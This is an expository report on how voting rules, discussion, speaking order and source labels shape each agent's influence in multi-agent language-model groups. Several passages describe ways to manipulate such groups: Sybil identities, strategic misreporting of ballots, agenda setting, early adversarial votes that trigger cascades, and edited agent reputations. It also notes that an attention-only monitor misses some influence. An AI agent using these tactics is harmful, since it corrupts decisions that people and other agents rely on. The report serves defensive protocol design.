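In what security researchers call a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) cite Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind them. Reid and colleagues recommend tying each agent to a verified person, so that other participants can see when several agents have the same owner. A group could then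 give each owner one vote.

Another defence is to give newcomers little weight. Under the rules that *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes for shared knowledge bases, *m* false identities can add only about *m* times the minimum voting weight. If that minimum were a tenth of a normal vote, ten false identities would count as much as one established agent. But creating a thousand agents costs almost nothing, so the proposal also includes limits on new identities and a registration cost for their operators.

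A group can also accidentally give one source too many votes. *Hidden Clones* (2026) points out that a large family of related models gets one vote per model, even though the family may provide only about one vote's worth of information. It proposes voting within each family and then among the families. This helps when the families differ in size and each family is right more often than not.

### Voting rules and strategic ballots

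With two options, an agent that wants A to win can do no better than vote for A. With three or more, an agent may get a better result by misstating its preferences on the ballot. This matters when agents represent people with different interests, or when one agent is adversarial.

In plurality voting, each agent names one option and the option with the most votes wins, even if it has less than half. In ranked voting, each agent puts the options in order. With three options, the Borda count gives 2 points to an agent's first choice, 1 to its second and 0 to its third. Instant-runoff voting, which also uses rankings, eliminates the option with the fewest first places, passes those ballots to their next choice and repeats until one option is left. Approval voting lets an agent approve any number of options, and cumulative voting lets it divide a fixed number of points among them.

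In this example, five agents vote on options A, B and C. Agents 1 and 2 prefer A, then B, then C. Agents 3 and 4 prefer B, then A, then C. Agent 5 prefers C, then B, then A. In approval voting, an honest agent approves its top two options. When agents divide 25 points among the options instead, an honest agent gives 15 to its first choice and 10 to its second. Ties go to the option that comes first in the alphabet.

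| Rule | Honest result | One agent's strategic ballot | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A 2, B 2, C 1: A wins the tie | Agent 5 votes for B | B wins 3–2 |
| Borda count | B 7, A 6, C 2 | Agent 1 ranks B last | A 6, B 6, C 3: A wins the tie |
| Instant runoff | C goes out, B beats A 3–2 | None helps | B wins |
| Approval | B 5, A 4, C 1 | Agent 1 approves only A | A 4, B 4, C 1: A wins the tie |
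| Cumulative | B 60, A 50, C 15 | Agent 1 gives A all 25 points | A 60, B 50, C 15 |

Under plurality, agent 5 abandons a favourite that can't win. Under the Borda count, agent 1 ranks its favourite's main rival below an option it likes less. Under approval and cumulative voting, agent 1 can withhold support from its second choice without reversing its true order of preference. Instant-runoff voting resists manipulation in this example, but in other elections an agent can gain by helping a weak opponent of its favourite reach the final round.

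In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that a voter can sometimes get an outcome it prefers by misreporting its ranking. This is true of any rule that picks one winner from the voters' rankings without using chance, allows at least three options to win, and doesn't let a single voter dictate the result. In the plurality vote, for example, Agent 5 gets its second choice instead of its last by naming B instead of C.

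*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) notes that the theorem does not show how difficult the manipulation is. The theorem also does not show how often the opportunity arises, and it does not apply to rules that use chance. If the group draws one ballot at random and adopts its first choice, no agent can gain by lying. But with one adversarial agent among the original five, that group would be right only 56% of the time, compared with 65.2% under majority rule.

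A strategic voter needs to know or guess how the others will vote. In the example, agent 5 has to know that C is losing, and agent 1 has to expect a close race between A and B. Collecting all the ballots before revealing any of them makes this harder, but it gives less protection when the agents' mistakes are predictable. The models in the Colombian-law test mostly made the same wrong choices, so an adversarial agent that knew which models were voting could guess which wrong answer would get the most honest votes.

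Strategic voting can also fail when several voters attempt it at once. *Trembling toward Duverger* (2026) gives an example with nine voters: four favour A, three favour B and two favour C. The two C supporters switch to B to stop A, which would put B ahead five votes to four. But the three B supporters, who like A almost as much as B and see C close behind, switch to A at the same time, so A wins with seven votes.

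### Who sets the agenda

An agent can also influence a vote by deciding which options the group compares, and in what order. This power is greatest when the majority's preferences form a cycle. Suppose agent 1 ranks the options A, B, C; agent 2 ranks them B, C, A; and agent 3 ranks them C, A, B. Then two of the three agents prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

If the group votes on two options and then pits the winner against the third, the outcome depends entirely on the order:

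| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| A against C | C | C against B | B |

The option that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order can choose the result without voting. The other agents can respond by voting strategically. If the first vote is between A and B, agent 1 can foresee that C, its last choice, will win if it votes for A. If it votes for B instead, B wins both rounds.

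Cycles are not very common in small groups. If three agents ranked three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or 5.6%, would produce one. An option that would beat each of the others in a direct vote wins regardless of the order of the votes, provided that the agents vote honestly and each vote is between two single options.

A group can also vote between sets of options, for example by choosing between large and small aircraft before it considers any particular model. The experiments in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) grew out of such a vote. Plott and Levine belonged to a large flying club that was about to vote on the size and composition of its fleet. They developed a theory of how members choose between sets of options, allowing different members to follow different rules, and applied it to the club's vote. They then ran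 laboratory experiments and concluded that the club's decision had not been an accident. They found that, within some range of circumstances, a person could control a group's decision through the agenda alone.

The extent of that range remained unclear. *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978) describes the effect as well established only in experiments that severely restricted communication among members. Agents that vote without discussion are under a similar restriction, although the experiments involved people.

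*Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, by Fischbacher and Schudy, reports a laboratory experiment in which committees voted on a known series of yes-or-no proposals. Chairs who could set the order of the votes arranged it in their own favour. The other members did little to punish them, because chairs reciprocated support more often than ordinary members did.

In an AI system, the agenda may be a few lines of code that list the candidate answers or set which two drafts to compare first. The order of the answers can matter even in a single vote. Kaesberg cites an earlier finding that the order in which language models see the answers affects how they vote. Shuffling the list separately for each agent would keep the order from always favoring the same answer.

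### What experiments with language-model voters have measured

Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) ran the experiment closest to the five-agent calculation in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*. Ten agents running on the same model ranked the answers to multiple-choice questions without seeing one another's rankings. Zhao and colleagues then replaced the agents one by one with agents that voted at random. With both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, most voting rules kept their accuracy until about four of the ten agents voted randomly, and plurality performed well compared with more elaborate rules.

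A single deciding agent that read the others' ballots was the first to fail. The ballots could also mislead it. When Zhao and colleagues gave the decider random ballots instead of real ones, its accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell from 82.1% to 70.9% with GPT-4, and from 64.7% to 36.9% with GPT-3.5. Random voting is a mild test of the other rules, though, because random votes scatter over several wrong answers, while adversarial agents can all back the same one.

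*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker et al., 2025) compared seven decision rules on six sets of questions, mainly with groups of three agents running on Llama 3 8B. Four were plurality, ranked, approval and cumulative voting. The other three required more than half, more than two-thirds or all of the agents to agree. The votes weren't independent, because the agents discussed each question for three rounds before voting.

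Consensus rules did better on three tests of knowledge, by 1.3 to 4.9 points. Voting did better on three tests of reasoning, by 0.2 points on StrategyQA, 13.1 on a reading test and 26.4 on a set of murder mysteries, an average of 13.2. The murder-mystery gap is probably weak evidence about the decision rules, because the small model had trouble following the instructions in the consensus setting. The large gain from voting disappeared with Llama 3 70B, which had no such trouble.

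These averages leave out approval voting, which produced no decision in 59% of cases because the agents tended to approve every answer. A selective agent would have great influence in such a group. If two of three agents approve every answer, the third decides the result by approving only one.

Kaesberg and colleagues also found that accuracy rose when agents worked more independently. On StrategyQA, it rose by 3.3 points when every agent drafted an answer before reading the others', and by 7.4 points when agents saw only one another's previous solutions, without further discussion. Kaesberg's thesis, which covers much of the same ground, adds a rule under which a judge picks the answer. Voting and judging both did better than consensus on logic-based tasks, while changing the information agents had when they voted made little difference.

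The better rule may depend on the model. *L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) tested groups of three agents on 264 yes-or-no questions about Japanese law. Under the consensus rule, the agents discussed each question until all three agreed, with a two-thirds majority as a fallback. Under the voting rule, they discussed it for a fixed number of rounds and then ranked the answers.

| Model | Consensus | Voting |
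|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 88.6% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 88.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.2% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.5% | 68.5% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit from having to agree, while smaller ones agree too readily and do better with a vote. The evidence is weak because it covers only four models, and several of the differences in score are about as large as the variation between repeated runs. Model size is also ambiguous, since Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. With Llama 3.1 8B, groups that had to agree and groups that voted both did worse than a single agent, which scored 71.9%.

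Accuracy is a poor measure when agents want different things. In *RoundTable* (Cho, Shu et al., 2024), three GPT-4o mini agents divided three goods, and each agent mainly wanted a different one. In each of ten rounds, they exchanged messages, proposed allocations and voted. The paper reports averages over 100 runs. Under unanimity, the agents ended with 48.5% of the highest possible total benefit, compared with 77% to 80% under the five other rules. But benefits were more equal under unanimity, with the worst-off agent receiving 88% as much as the best-off, compared with 58% under plurality. This may be partly because groups that needed unanimity kept the existing allocation in 93% of rounds.

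The agents in Cho and colleagues' experiment weren't very good at pursuing their own interests. They proposed an allocation better for themselves than the current one in only 19% to 35% of rounds, depending on the rule. More strategic agents might have produced quite different results.

None of these experiments included an agent that deliberately manipulated the vote. Kaesberg and colleagues, Kaesberg's thesis, and Nguyen and colleagues measured only answer quality. Their results therefore show which rules help honest agents, but not how much one adversarial agent could change the result.

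*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou et al., 2026) presents a test of strategic voting but reports no results for language models. The test consists of 600 small elections under five rules, with five voters and three to five options. The model sees the other four ballots, and in half of the elections it can get a better outcome by misreporting its preferences. A program checks every possible ballot to find those that would help. In the elections where manipulation was possible, a random ballot improved the voter's outcome 22.0% of the time, so a language model would have to beat that figure to show any skill. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which more than 100,000 small neural networks learned to manipulate elections with limited information. The Borda count was relatively easy for them to exploit, and instant-runoff voting was relatively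 difficult.

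## What does discussion before the decision do to each agent's influence?

When agents discuss a question before voting, each can change the others' votes and may change its own. If five agents favor A over B by three to two, a B supporter who persuades one A supporter reverses the result. But an agent that gives in to the others loses the influence its own vote would have had. Both can happen even when every agent is honest.

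### How agents revise their answers

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) sets out the form of peer discussion that many later studies follow. Each agent first answers the question alone. The software then copies the other agents' responses into each agent's next prompt and asks for an updated answer. All agents respond simultaneously in each round.

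In one example, agents had to count the gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. Agent 1 answered 225 and agent 2 answered 595, which is correct. After reading agent 2's solution, agent 1 corrected the number of rubies but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. A round later, it changed its answer to 595. In its last message, it said only that it had reviewed the solutions and agreed, so it's unclear whether it checked the sum or accepted the answer without checking.

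Du and colleagues mainly used three agents and two rounds, with the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. On 100 arithmetic problems, one agent scored 67.0%, a majority vote 69.0% and discussion 81.8%. On 100 school mathematics problems, the scores were 77%, 81% and 85%. In some cases the group reached the correct answer after every agent started out wrong, which a vote on the first answers could not have done. But the agents were "agreeable", and some groups confidently settled on a wrong answer. Prompts that made agents more stubborn slowed agreement and improved the final answers.

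### Why discussion may add little to a vote

Discussion helped much less in later experiments. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) gave groups of five agents seven sets of questions and compared discussion with a majority vote on the agents' first answers. The table gives average accuracy. For discussion, it shows the best result from any form they tried.

| Model | One agent | Vote on first answers | Best discussion |
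|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |

Discussion did score higher than voting on some individual tests. With three GPT-4 agents, the two methods scored within 1.5 points of each other on each of four tests.

Part of the disagreement with Du and colleagues may come from how a program extracts the agents' answers. When Choi and colleagues used the 2023 extraction method with Qwen on school mathematics, discussion beat voting by 75.3% to 67.0%. When they made agents state the final answer in a fixed format, voting beat discussion by 94.0% to 88.7%.

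They explain the weak effect of discussion with a mathematical model in which an agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total count. It then reads everyone's answers, including its own, and adds one to the matching count for each. For the correct answer A:

new belief in A = (*a* + *k*) ÷ (*S* + *n*)

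Here *a* is the agent's count for A, *S* is its total count, *n* is the number of agents and *k* is the number that answered A. If all agents hold the same belief, *k* is on average *n* × *a*/*S*, so the new belief is still *a*/*S* on average. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

Suppose each of five agents starts with a count of 7 for A and 3 for B, which gives a 70% belief in A. If three agents answer A and two answer B, everyone's belief in A falls to 10/15, or 66.7%. If all five answer A, it rises to 80%. The average belief across all possible sets of answers, weighted by probability, stays at 70%.

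The model also implies that early answers have more influence than late ones, and that correct and wrong answers given in the same round have equal influence. Changing one agent's first answer from B to A raises everyone's belief in A by 1/15, and on average that shift lasts for the rest of the discussion. The same change one round later raises it by only 1/20, because the total count has grown.

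The group's vote can become less accurate even when the average belief stays constant. In the example, a vote on the first answers is right 83.7% of the time, and a vote after one round of discussion is right 82.6% of the time. Each agent is still right 70% of the time, but all five now hold the same updated belief, so an unlucky set of first answers makes them all more likely to be wrong at once.

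### Where the model's assumptions fail

The result requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads, itself included. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition. Agents linked in a line or ring may not, because they read different answers and their beliefs diverge. In a group of mixed ability, a weak agent's expected accuracy can rise as it reads stronger agents' answers, while the stronger agents' expected accuracy falls. The group's pooled belief still remains constant on average if all the agents read one another and have equal total counts.

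A larger limitation is that agents in the model only count answers. They don't examine the reasoning behind them, notice an arithmetic error or trust one agent more than another. The model also covers only simultaneous rounds.

Choi and colleagues report that the agents' average accuracy stayed nearly flat over five rounds, as the model predicts. Their figures show an exception with Qwen on formal logic, where average accuracy fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. On arithmetic, the first-round average was only 54.0%, while single agents scored 81.4%. Much of the loss in accuracy may therefore have happened when the agents first read one another's work.

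In another test, Choi and colleagues broke the symmetry by making every agent keep a correct answer once it had given one. After five rounds, Qwen averaged 82.9%, compared with 70.8% for ordinary discussion, but this method requires knowing the correct answers. Two practical versions, which favoured the majority's answer instead, reached at most 76.3%, slightly below the plain vote.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the neutral result with a 2025 theorem by Hu and colleagues, under which discussion can beat a majority vote. In that theorem, a response that closely fits the truth raises the expected accuracy of the next round. The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions about how agents treat what they read. Which one applies depends on whether real agents can recognise a good answer.

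### What changes an agent's mind

Batra and colleagues isolated the effect of reading what other agents wrote by running a control in which agents reconsidered their answers alone. Each group had three copies of Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 4 E4B. The 2,400 questions covered knowledge and reasoning, moral judgement, and safety.

Batra and colleagues studied cases where an agent changed its answer to a question with fixed options. They made the agent choose after it had read the messages but before it wrote any reasoning. With Qwen, this early choice matched the agent's eventual answer in 65.4% of changes during discussion, compared with 22.3% when the agent reconsidered alone. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma.

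Inserting neutral filler before Qwen's forced choice barely changed the gap, but inserting reasoning about an unrelated question nearly closed it (52.6% and 48.0%). The measurement is therefore sensitive to what the agent has just read or written. Even so, an agent's stated reasons are weak evidence of what persuaded it, because it has often chosen before writing them. In the remaining third to half of the changes, the agent's own reasoning may still have affected the choice.

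The reasoning in other agents' messages sways an agent more than their bare answers do. With Qwen, reading only the answers raised the odds that an agent would prefer a disagreeing peer's answer to its own by a factor of about 1.8 on average. Reading only the reasoning raised them by a factor of about 3.7. An agent that explains itself well can therefore have much more influence than its single vote gives it, whether or not its explanation is correct.

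Hiding final answers is a poor way to keep agents independent. When Kaesberg and colleagues let Llama 3 8B agents share their reasoning but not their solutions, the agents' answers became more alike and accuracy on StrategyQA fell by 6.4 points.

Batra and colleagues also traced this influence inside the models by blocking attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier text, to the other agents' messages. This removed the messages' entire effect in Llama and Gemma but only 80% of it in Qwen, which also carries context through a second mechanism. A monitor that examined only attention would miss part of the influence in such a model.

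### Labels are part of the protocol

An agent's influence also depends on how the prompt describes that agent. Batra and colleagues presented the same message but described its source as either a professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. In a separate test, they swapped the labels that marked which text was the receiving agent's own earlier answer and which came from another agent.

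The table gives the approximate factor by which each change of label multiplied the odds of the reader choosing the answer in the text.

| Change of label | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From poor to strong record | 1.8 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| From member of the public to professor | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| From another agent's text to the reader's own | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

Track record outweighed status in all three models. Compared with a source with no description, a professor with a poor record had 18% lower odds of persuading Qwen and more than 60% lower odds of persuading the other two. A text's position in the prompt had almost no effect.

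The experimenters made up these records and titles, and the readers could not check them. A developer who introduces one agent as "the senior analyst with an excellent record" may therefore give it extra influence before it has contributed anything, and an adversary who can edit the descriptions could do the same.

Agents favour their earlier answers partly because the prompt labels those answers as their own. Replacing the transcript with a summary that doesn't say which agent gave which answer may weaken this inertia, which would make agents easier to correct but also easier to mislead.

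### Early majorities usually win

Batra and colleagues found that three rounds of discussion improved accuracy only slightly over a vote on the agents' first answers and made shared errors more common. These results cover only questions where the software could read every agent's answer.

| Effect of discussion | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy compared with the first vote | +1.2 points | +0.5 points | +1.2 points |
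| Unanimous wrong answers compared with reconsidering alone | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |

The accuracy gain for Llama was too small to distinguish from zero. With Qwen, the share of questions on which all three agents agreed on a wrong answer rose from 6.6% to 9.8%. This matters for any system that acts without further review when all its agents agree.

Most groups that began with a two-to-one split and became unanimous adopted the original majority's answer (76% with Qwen, 73% with Llama and 83% with Gemma). If each agent's first answer had an equal chance of being adopted, the figure would be 67%. The majority had somewhat more influence than its size alone would give it, although for Llama the difference could be due to chance.

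With Qwen and Gemma, the initial majority won about equally often whether the group ended up right or wrong. With Llama, however, the initial majority had supplied only 64% of the correct answers that groups united on, compared with 80% of the wrong ones. A lone agent or a newly proposed answer thus corrected the majority more often than these overall rates suggest. But when the initial majority was wrong, both Qwen and Llama groups ended unanimous on its answer 76% of the time. When agents reconsidered alone, they ended unanimous on that answer in 54% of cases with Qwen and 43% with Llama.

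Batra and colleagues extended 600 of the discussions to twelve rounds. In 70% to 90% of these groups, depending on the model, no agent changed its answer after the first round. Among groups that initially disagreed, 94% to 99% were unanimous by the end, compared with about 36% when agents reconsidered alone. After discussion, three agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 effective independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 without communication.

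Once three agents agree, none of them can change the outcome of a majority vote by switching its own vote. Agents have most of their influence in the first exchange, and a record of the final votes shows almost none of it. These results come from small models and groups of identical agents, so larger models or mixed groups may stay more independent.

### When a correct minority prevails

The best argument for discussion is that one agent may have found the right answer while most of the others missed it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, split the gain over voting into three parts, each measured as a share of all questions:

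gain = correct minorities that prevail + correct answers found during discussion − correct majorities lost

In one test, four slightly altered copies of Qwen3-4B, chosen so that their answers would complement one another, answered 300 general-knowledge questions. Their first vote was right on 72.3% of the questions, and at least one agent's first answer was right on 84.0%. Five rounds of discussion raised accuracy by 4.0 percentage points, while a perfect judge of the first answers could have raised it by 11.7.

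In Zhao, Zhang and colleagues' model, a correct minority wins when the evidence for its answer outweighs the majority's advantage in numbers and any initial bias in the reader. To test whether agents respond to evidence at all, they took correct and incorrect explanations of equal length and removed the stated answers. The correct explanation left the reader more favourable to the right answer with both Qwen3-4B and OLMo 3 7B, and on both sets of questions. This is direct evidence against the assumption that agents only count how many others support each answer.

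The same study also compared an agent's original correct response with short messages that simply supported the right answer. The response had about as much effect as two of these messages on difficult science questions, and more than three on general-knowledge questions. A well-argued correct answer can therefore sometimes overcome a small majority.

How much discussion helps depends on the model. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found almost no gain from discussion with the older and smaller Qwen2.5-3B, but a lasting gain with Qwen3-4B. Across eight tests with Qwen3-4B, ordinary four-agent discussion scored 74.8% on average, and a vote among 20 answers scored 71.6%. Most of that difference came from 60 moral questions, on which the score rose from 30% to 50%. With OLMo 3 7B, discussion scored 60.1% and the vote scored 58.2%.

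Training agents to critique what they read before they update may help, as *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) describes. In the paper's mathematical analysis, which adds this private critique to the neutral model, expected accuracy rises if the critique favours the truth.

### How to keep opinions independent

When agents answer privately before a discussion, they may keep ideas they would otherwise drop. In Kaesberg and colleagues' standard discussion, the first agent drafted a solution, and the others often refined it instead of proposing their own. Having every agent draft separately raised accuracy on StrategyQA and made the final answers less alike.

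In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generate extra first answers and start the discussion with the most varied selection, so that the correct answer is more likely to be present. Their proof that this helps assumes that more distinct answers never make success less likely, which may not hold if the extra answers are convincing mistakes.

Zhu and colleagues also trained agents to state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10 and to consider one another's scores. Together, the two changes beat both ordinary discussion and majority voting on six sets of questions. This kind of protocol is designed to give confident agents more influence, so it depends on their confidence being accurate. When Du and colleagues simply asked GPT-3.5 agents how confident they were, they reported high confidence in all their answers.

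Stopping discussion early takes less computation and is often no less accurate. When every agent read every other, Choi and colleagues' average accuracy fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five with Qwen, and from 69.3% to 67.6% with Llama. Kaesberg and colleagues also found a slight overall decline between one and ten rounds, despite a jump at the tenth. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that most of the benefit came by the second or third round.

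Longer discussions also remove alternative answers. In the 300-question test with Qwen3-4B, the share of questions on which at least one agent had the right answer fell from 84.0% at the start to 76.3% after five rounds. By then the majority was also right on 76.3% of questions, so whenever it was wrong, no agent still had the right answer. A system can guard against this loss by saving the agents' first answers and separately checking the questions on which they disagreed, even if they later agree.

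An agent that checks the final answer should probably not read the discussion first. When Kaesberg and colleagues asked agents whether they wanted to challenge a final answer, agents that saw the discussion history did so 60% less often on StrategyQA. But extra challenges are useful only if the checker can find a better answer, and in that experiment the replacement answers were no better overall.

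The evidence for hiding identities is indirect. Hiding them would remove the titles and unverified records behind the label effects that Batra and colleagues measured, but it would also remove accurate records that could help agents weigh one another's answers. Anonymity also doesn't stop agents from converging. Batra and colleagues followed Choi and colleagues' procedure, which attributes each message only to "one of the agents", and their groups still lost nearly all their independence.

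## Does it matter who speaks first and who speaks last?

When agents speak in turn, only the first speaker answers without having read anyone else, so the speaking order affects how much influence each agent has. Experiments seem to disagree about who benefits, largely because the experimenters changed different things. In one experiment, the agent that opened the discussion gained influence, while in another, the answers at the end of the list had the most influence. A third found that one model tended to keep its answers under one protocol and readily changed them under another.

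### When the strongest agent speaks first

Xu and colleagues tested teams of two weaker agents and one stronger agent in four-round discussions, changing only whether the stronger agent spoke first or last in every round. The experiment covered ten pairs of models and 798 multiple-choice questions. The weaker agents ran on models such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout. The stronger agent always ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3 Flash, so the results may not hold for other strong models.

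The table gives the stronger agent's prevail rate, its share of the disagreements that ended on one side's solo answer, and the group's accuracy.

| Questions | Prevail rate, strong agent first | Prevail rate, strong agent last | Accuracy, strong agent first | Accuracy, strong agent last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 82.2% | 63.1% | 75.0% | 73.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 74.7% | 53.6% | 60.7% | 58.6% |
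| SuperGPQA (285 disciplines) | 81.1% | 45.2% | 54.0% | 49.3% |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 81.4% | 73.3% | 85.5% | 84.0% |
| Average | 79.8% | 58.8% | 68.8% | 66.4% |

The stronger agent's prevail rate was 21 points lower when it spoke last, but the group's accuracy was only 2.3 points lower. The prevail rate covers about 45% of the questions, so order changed which side won on roughly 9% of all questions. On many of those, both sides were wrong or the weaker side was right. In either order, the groups beat the 62.3% that the stronger models scored on their own.

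Over four rounds, the two orders differ only in their opening and closing turns. With S for the stronger agent and W for each weaker one, one order repeats S, W, W and the other repeats W, W, S. Moving the opening S of the first sequence to the end produces the second, so the order effect has to come from the opening and closing turns.

One of the discussions shows how the first speakers can decide the outcome. Three agents were asked what determines the standard dimensions of a key, the small metal part that locks a wheel to a shaft. Working alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the correct answer, the diameter of the shaft. In the discussion, it spoke after two agents that had chosen the thickness of the key. It adopted their answer at once and never mentioned its own. The other two therefore never saw the correct answer, and all three kept the wrong one to the end.

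The stronger agent loses less influence by speaking last when the gap in ability is larger. For every ten points added to the gap between the two models' solo scores, this loss of influence shrank by about four points. The loss in accuracy showed no such trend.

### Telling the last speaker to hold its ground

Xu and colleagues then tried to restore the last speaker's influence with a prompt. They gave some agents what they call a low-agreeableness instruction, to challenge flaws in others' reasoning and keep their own answers unless they met strong counter-evidence. They told other agents to accommodate others and favour compromise. The stronger agent always spoke last.

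| Instruction | Change in strong agent's prevail rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent less agreeable | +9.6 points | +1.6 points |
| Strong agent more agreeable | −11.1 points | −5.1 points |
| Weak agents less agreeable | −4.8 points | −2.4 points |
| Weak agents more agreeable | +3.8 points | 0.0 points |

Speaking last reduced the strong agent's influence, and prompting it to be less agreeable restored slightly under half of what it had lost. In the discussion about the key, the strong agent kept its correct answer under this prompt, and both weaker agents adopted that answer in the next round. Making the weaker agents more agreeable as well raised the prevail rate further, to 71.4%, but accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.2%. The weaker agents were sometimes right, and a group that always defers to its strongest member loses those correct answers.

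The evidence for the low-agreeableness prompt is weaker than it looks in the table. Prompts for high or low extraversion also moved three to four points of influence away from the side that received them, so a personality prompt may have some effect regardless of its content. With GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3 Flash, a simpler low-agreeableness prompt gave an accuracy of 74.2%, about the same as no prompt. To use the prompt, a developer also has to know which agent is strongest, and could then let that agent speak first instead.

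### How early answers start a cascade

Economists call a run of decisions an "information cascade" when people follow those before them and ignore their own evidence. This can happen even if everyone reasons well. Once people start to follow, their choices no longer reveal what they know, so the group stops learning.

The five agents from the earlier example can produce a cascade if they vote in turn. Each agent's private evidence points to the correct answer, A, 70% of the time, and each agent sees the earlier votes but not the evidence behind them. The first agent follows its own evidence. If the second agent's evidence conflicts with the first vote, the two pieces of evidence cancel out, and the second agent breaks the tie by following its own. If the first two votes match, the third agent can infer two pieces of evidence for that answer and has at most one against it, so it votes the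 same way. The fourth and fifth agents do the same. If the first two votes differ, they cancel out and the third agent follows its own evidence, as the first did.

| | All vote at once | Agents vote in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 83.7% | 81.9% |
| All five are right | 16.8% | 49.0% |
| All five are wrong | 0.2% | 9.0% |
| Influence of the first or second agent's evidence | 26.5% | 38.6% |
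| Influence of any later agent's evidence | 26.5% | 17.6% |

Voting in turn roughly doubles the influence of the first two agents relative to the others, where an agent's influence is the rise in the chance of a correct decision when its evidence points to A instead of B. In a group of five, voting in turn lowers accuracy only slightly, but it makes unanimity much less informative. A unanimous group is wrong 15.5% of the time if the agents vote in turn and 1.4% of the time if they vote at once. However many agents are added, accuracy never rises above 84.5% when they vote in turn, while eleven agents voting at once reach 92.2%.

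An adversarial agent that always votes for B does the most damage when it votes early. If the other agents treat its vote as honest, the group is right 54.9% of the time when that agent votes first or second and 69.6% of the time when it votes later. When all five agents vote at once, the group is right 65.2% of the time.

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) had students take turns guessing which of two urns was in use. One urn held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and the other held the reverse. Each student privately saw one ball drawn from the urn in use, heard the earlier students' guesses, and earned money for a correct guess. When the early guesses clearly favored one urn, later students usually followed them even if their own ball suggested the other. Some of these cascades settled on the wrong urn.

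*Effects of Straw Polls on Group Decision Making* (Davis, Stasson and colleagues, 1988) reports a similar effect in human mock juries. When jurors voted one after another in a non-binding straw poll, an opening run of votes for one verdict could make later jurors more likely to vote for it.

Unlike the voters in this example, language-model agents usually share their reasoning as well as their answers, so a good explanation can break a cascade, as in the discussion about the key. But agents may also join a cascade too readily. In Xu and colleagues' teams, the two weaker agents were copies of one model, run at the setting that makes its output least random. The second copy's agreement with the first was therefore weak evidence, and a stronger agent that treated their answers as two independent opinions gave them too much weight.

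### When the last answer in a prompt counts most

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, found by contrast an advantage at the end of the order. Ten agents first answered each question separately. Each agent then read the answers in a single prompt and updated its own. In the "Truth Last" arrangement, the experimenters, who knew the correct answers, placed the agents that had answered correctly at the end of the order.

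The table shows the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, over an ordinary fixed order. The last two columns are for an order that instead puts the answer with the most support last, which doesn't require knowing which answer is correct.

| Model | Logic, truth last | Geometry, truth last | Logic, most common answer last | Geometry, most common answer last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.8 | 22.8 | 8.8 | 3.2 |
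| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.4 | 11.2 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 13.6 | 24.4 | 9.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.2 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.0 | 4.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The small models gained most. Qwen-Plus had little room to improve because it already scored 94.0% on the logic problems. Truth Last can't be used in practice, because a developer who knew which answers were correct wouldn't need the discussion. The practical version gained much less, and it favours the most common answer even when that answer is wrong. With Qwen2.5-3B, it scored 50.0% on logic, below the 54.0% from a simple vote among separate answers.

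Zhang and colleagues also tested how many late answers it takes to overturn an early majority. For each of three logic questions, they collected 40 correct and 40 wrong answers. Qwen2.5-7B then read them in different orders and gave its own answer, 50 times for each arrangement.

| Answers in the order the model read them | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 correct | 100% right | 100% right | 98% right |
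| 40 correct, then 20 wrong | 22% right | 32% right | 8% right |
| 40 correct, then 40 wrong | 0% right | 4% right | 2% right |
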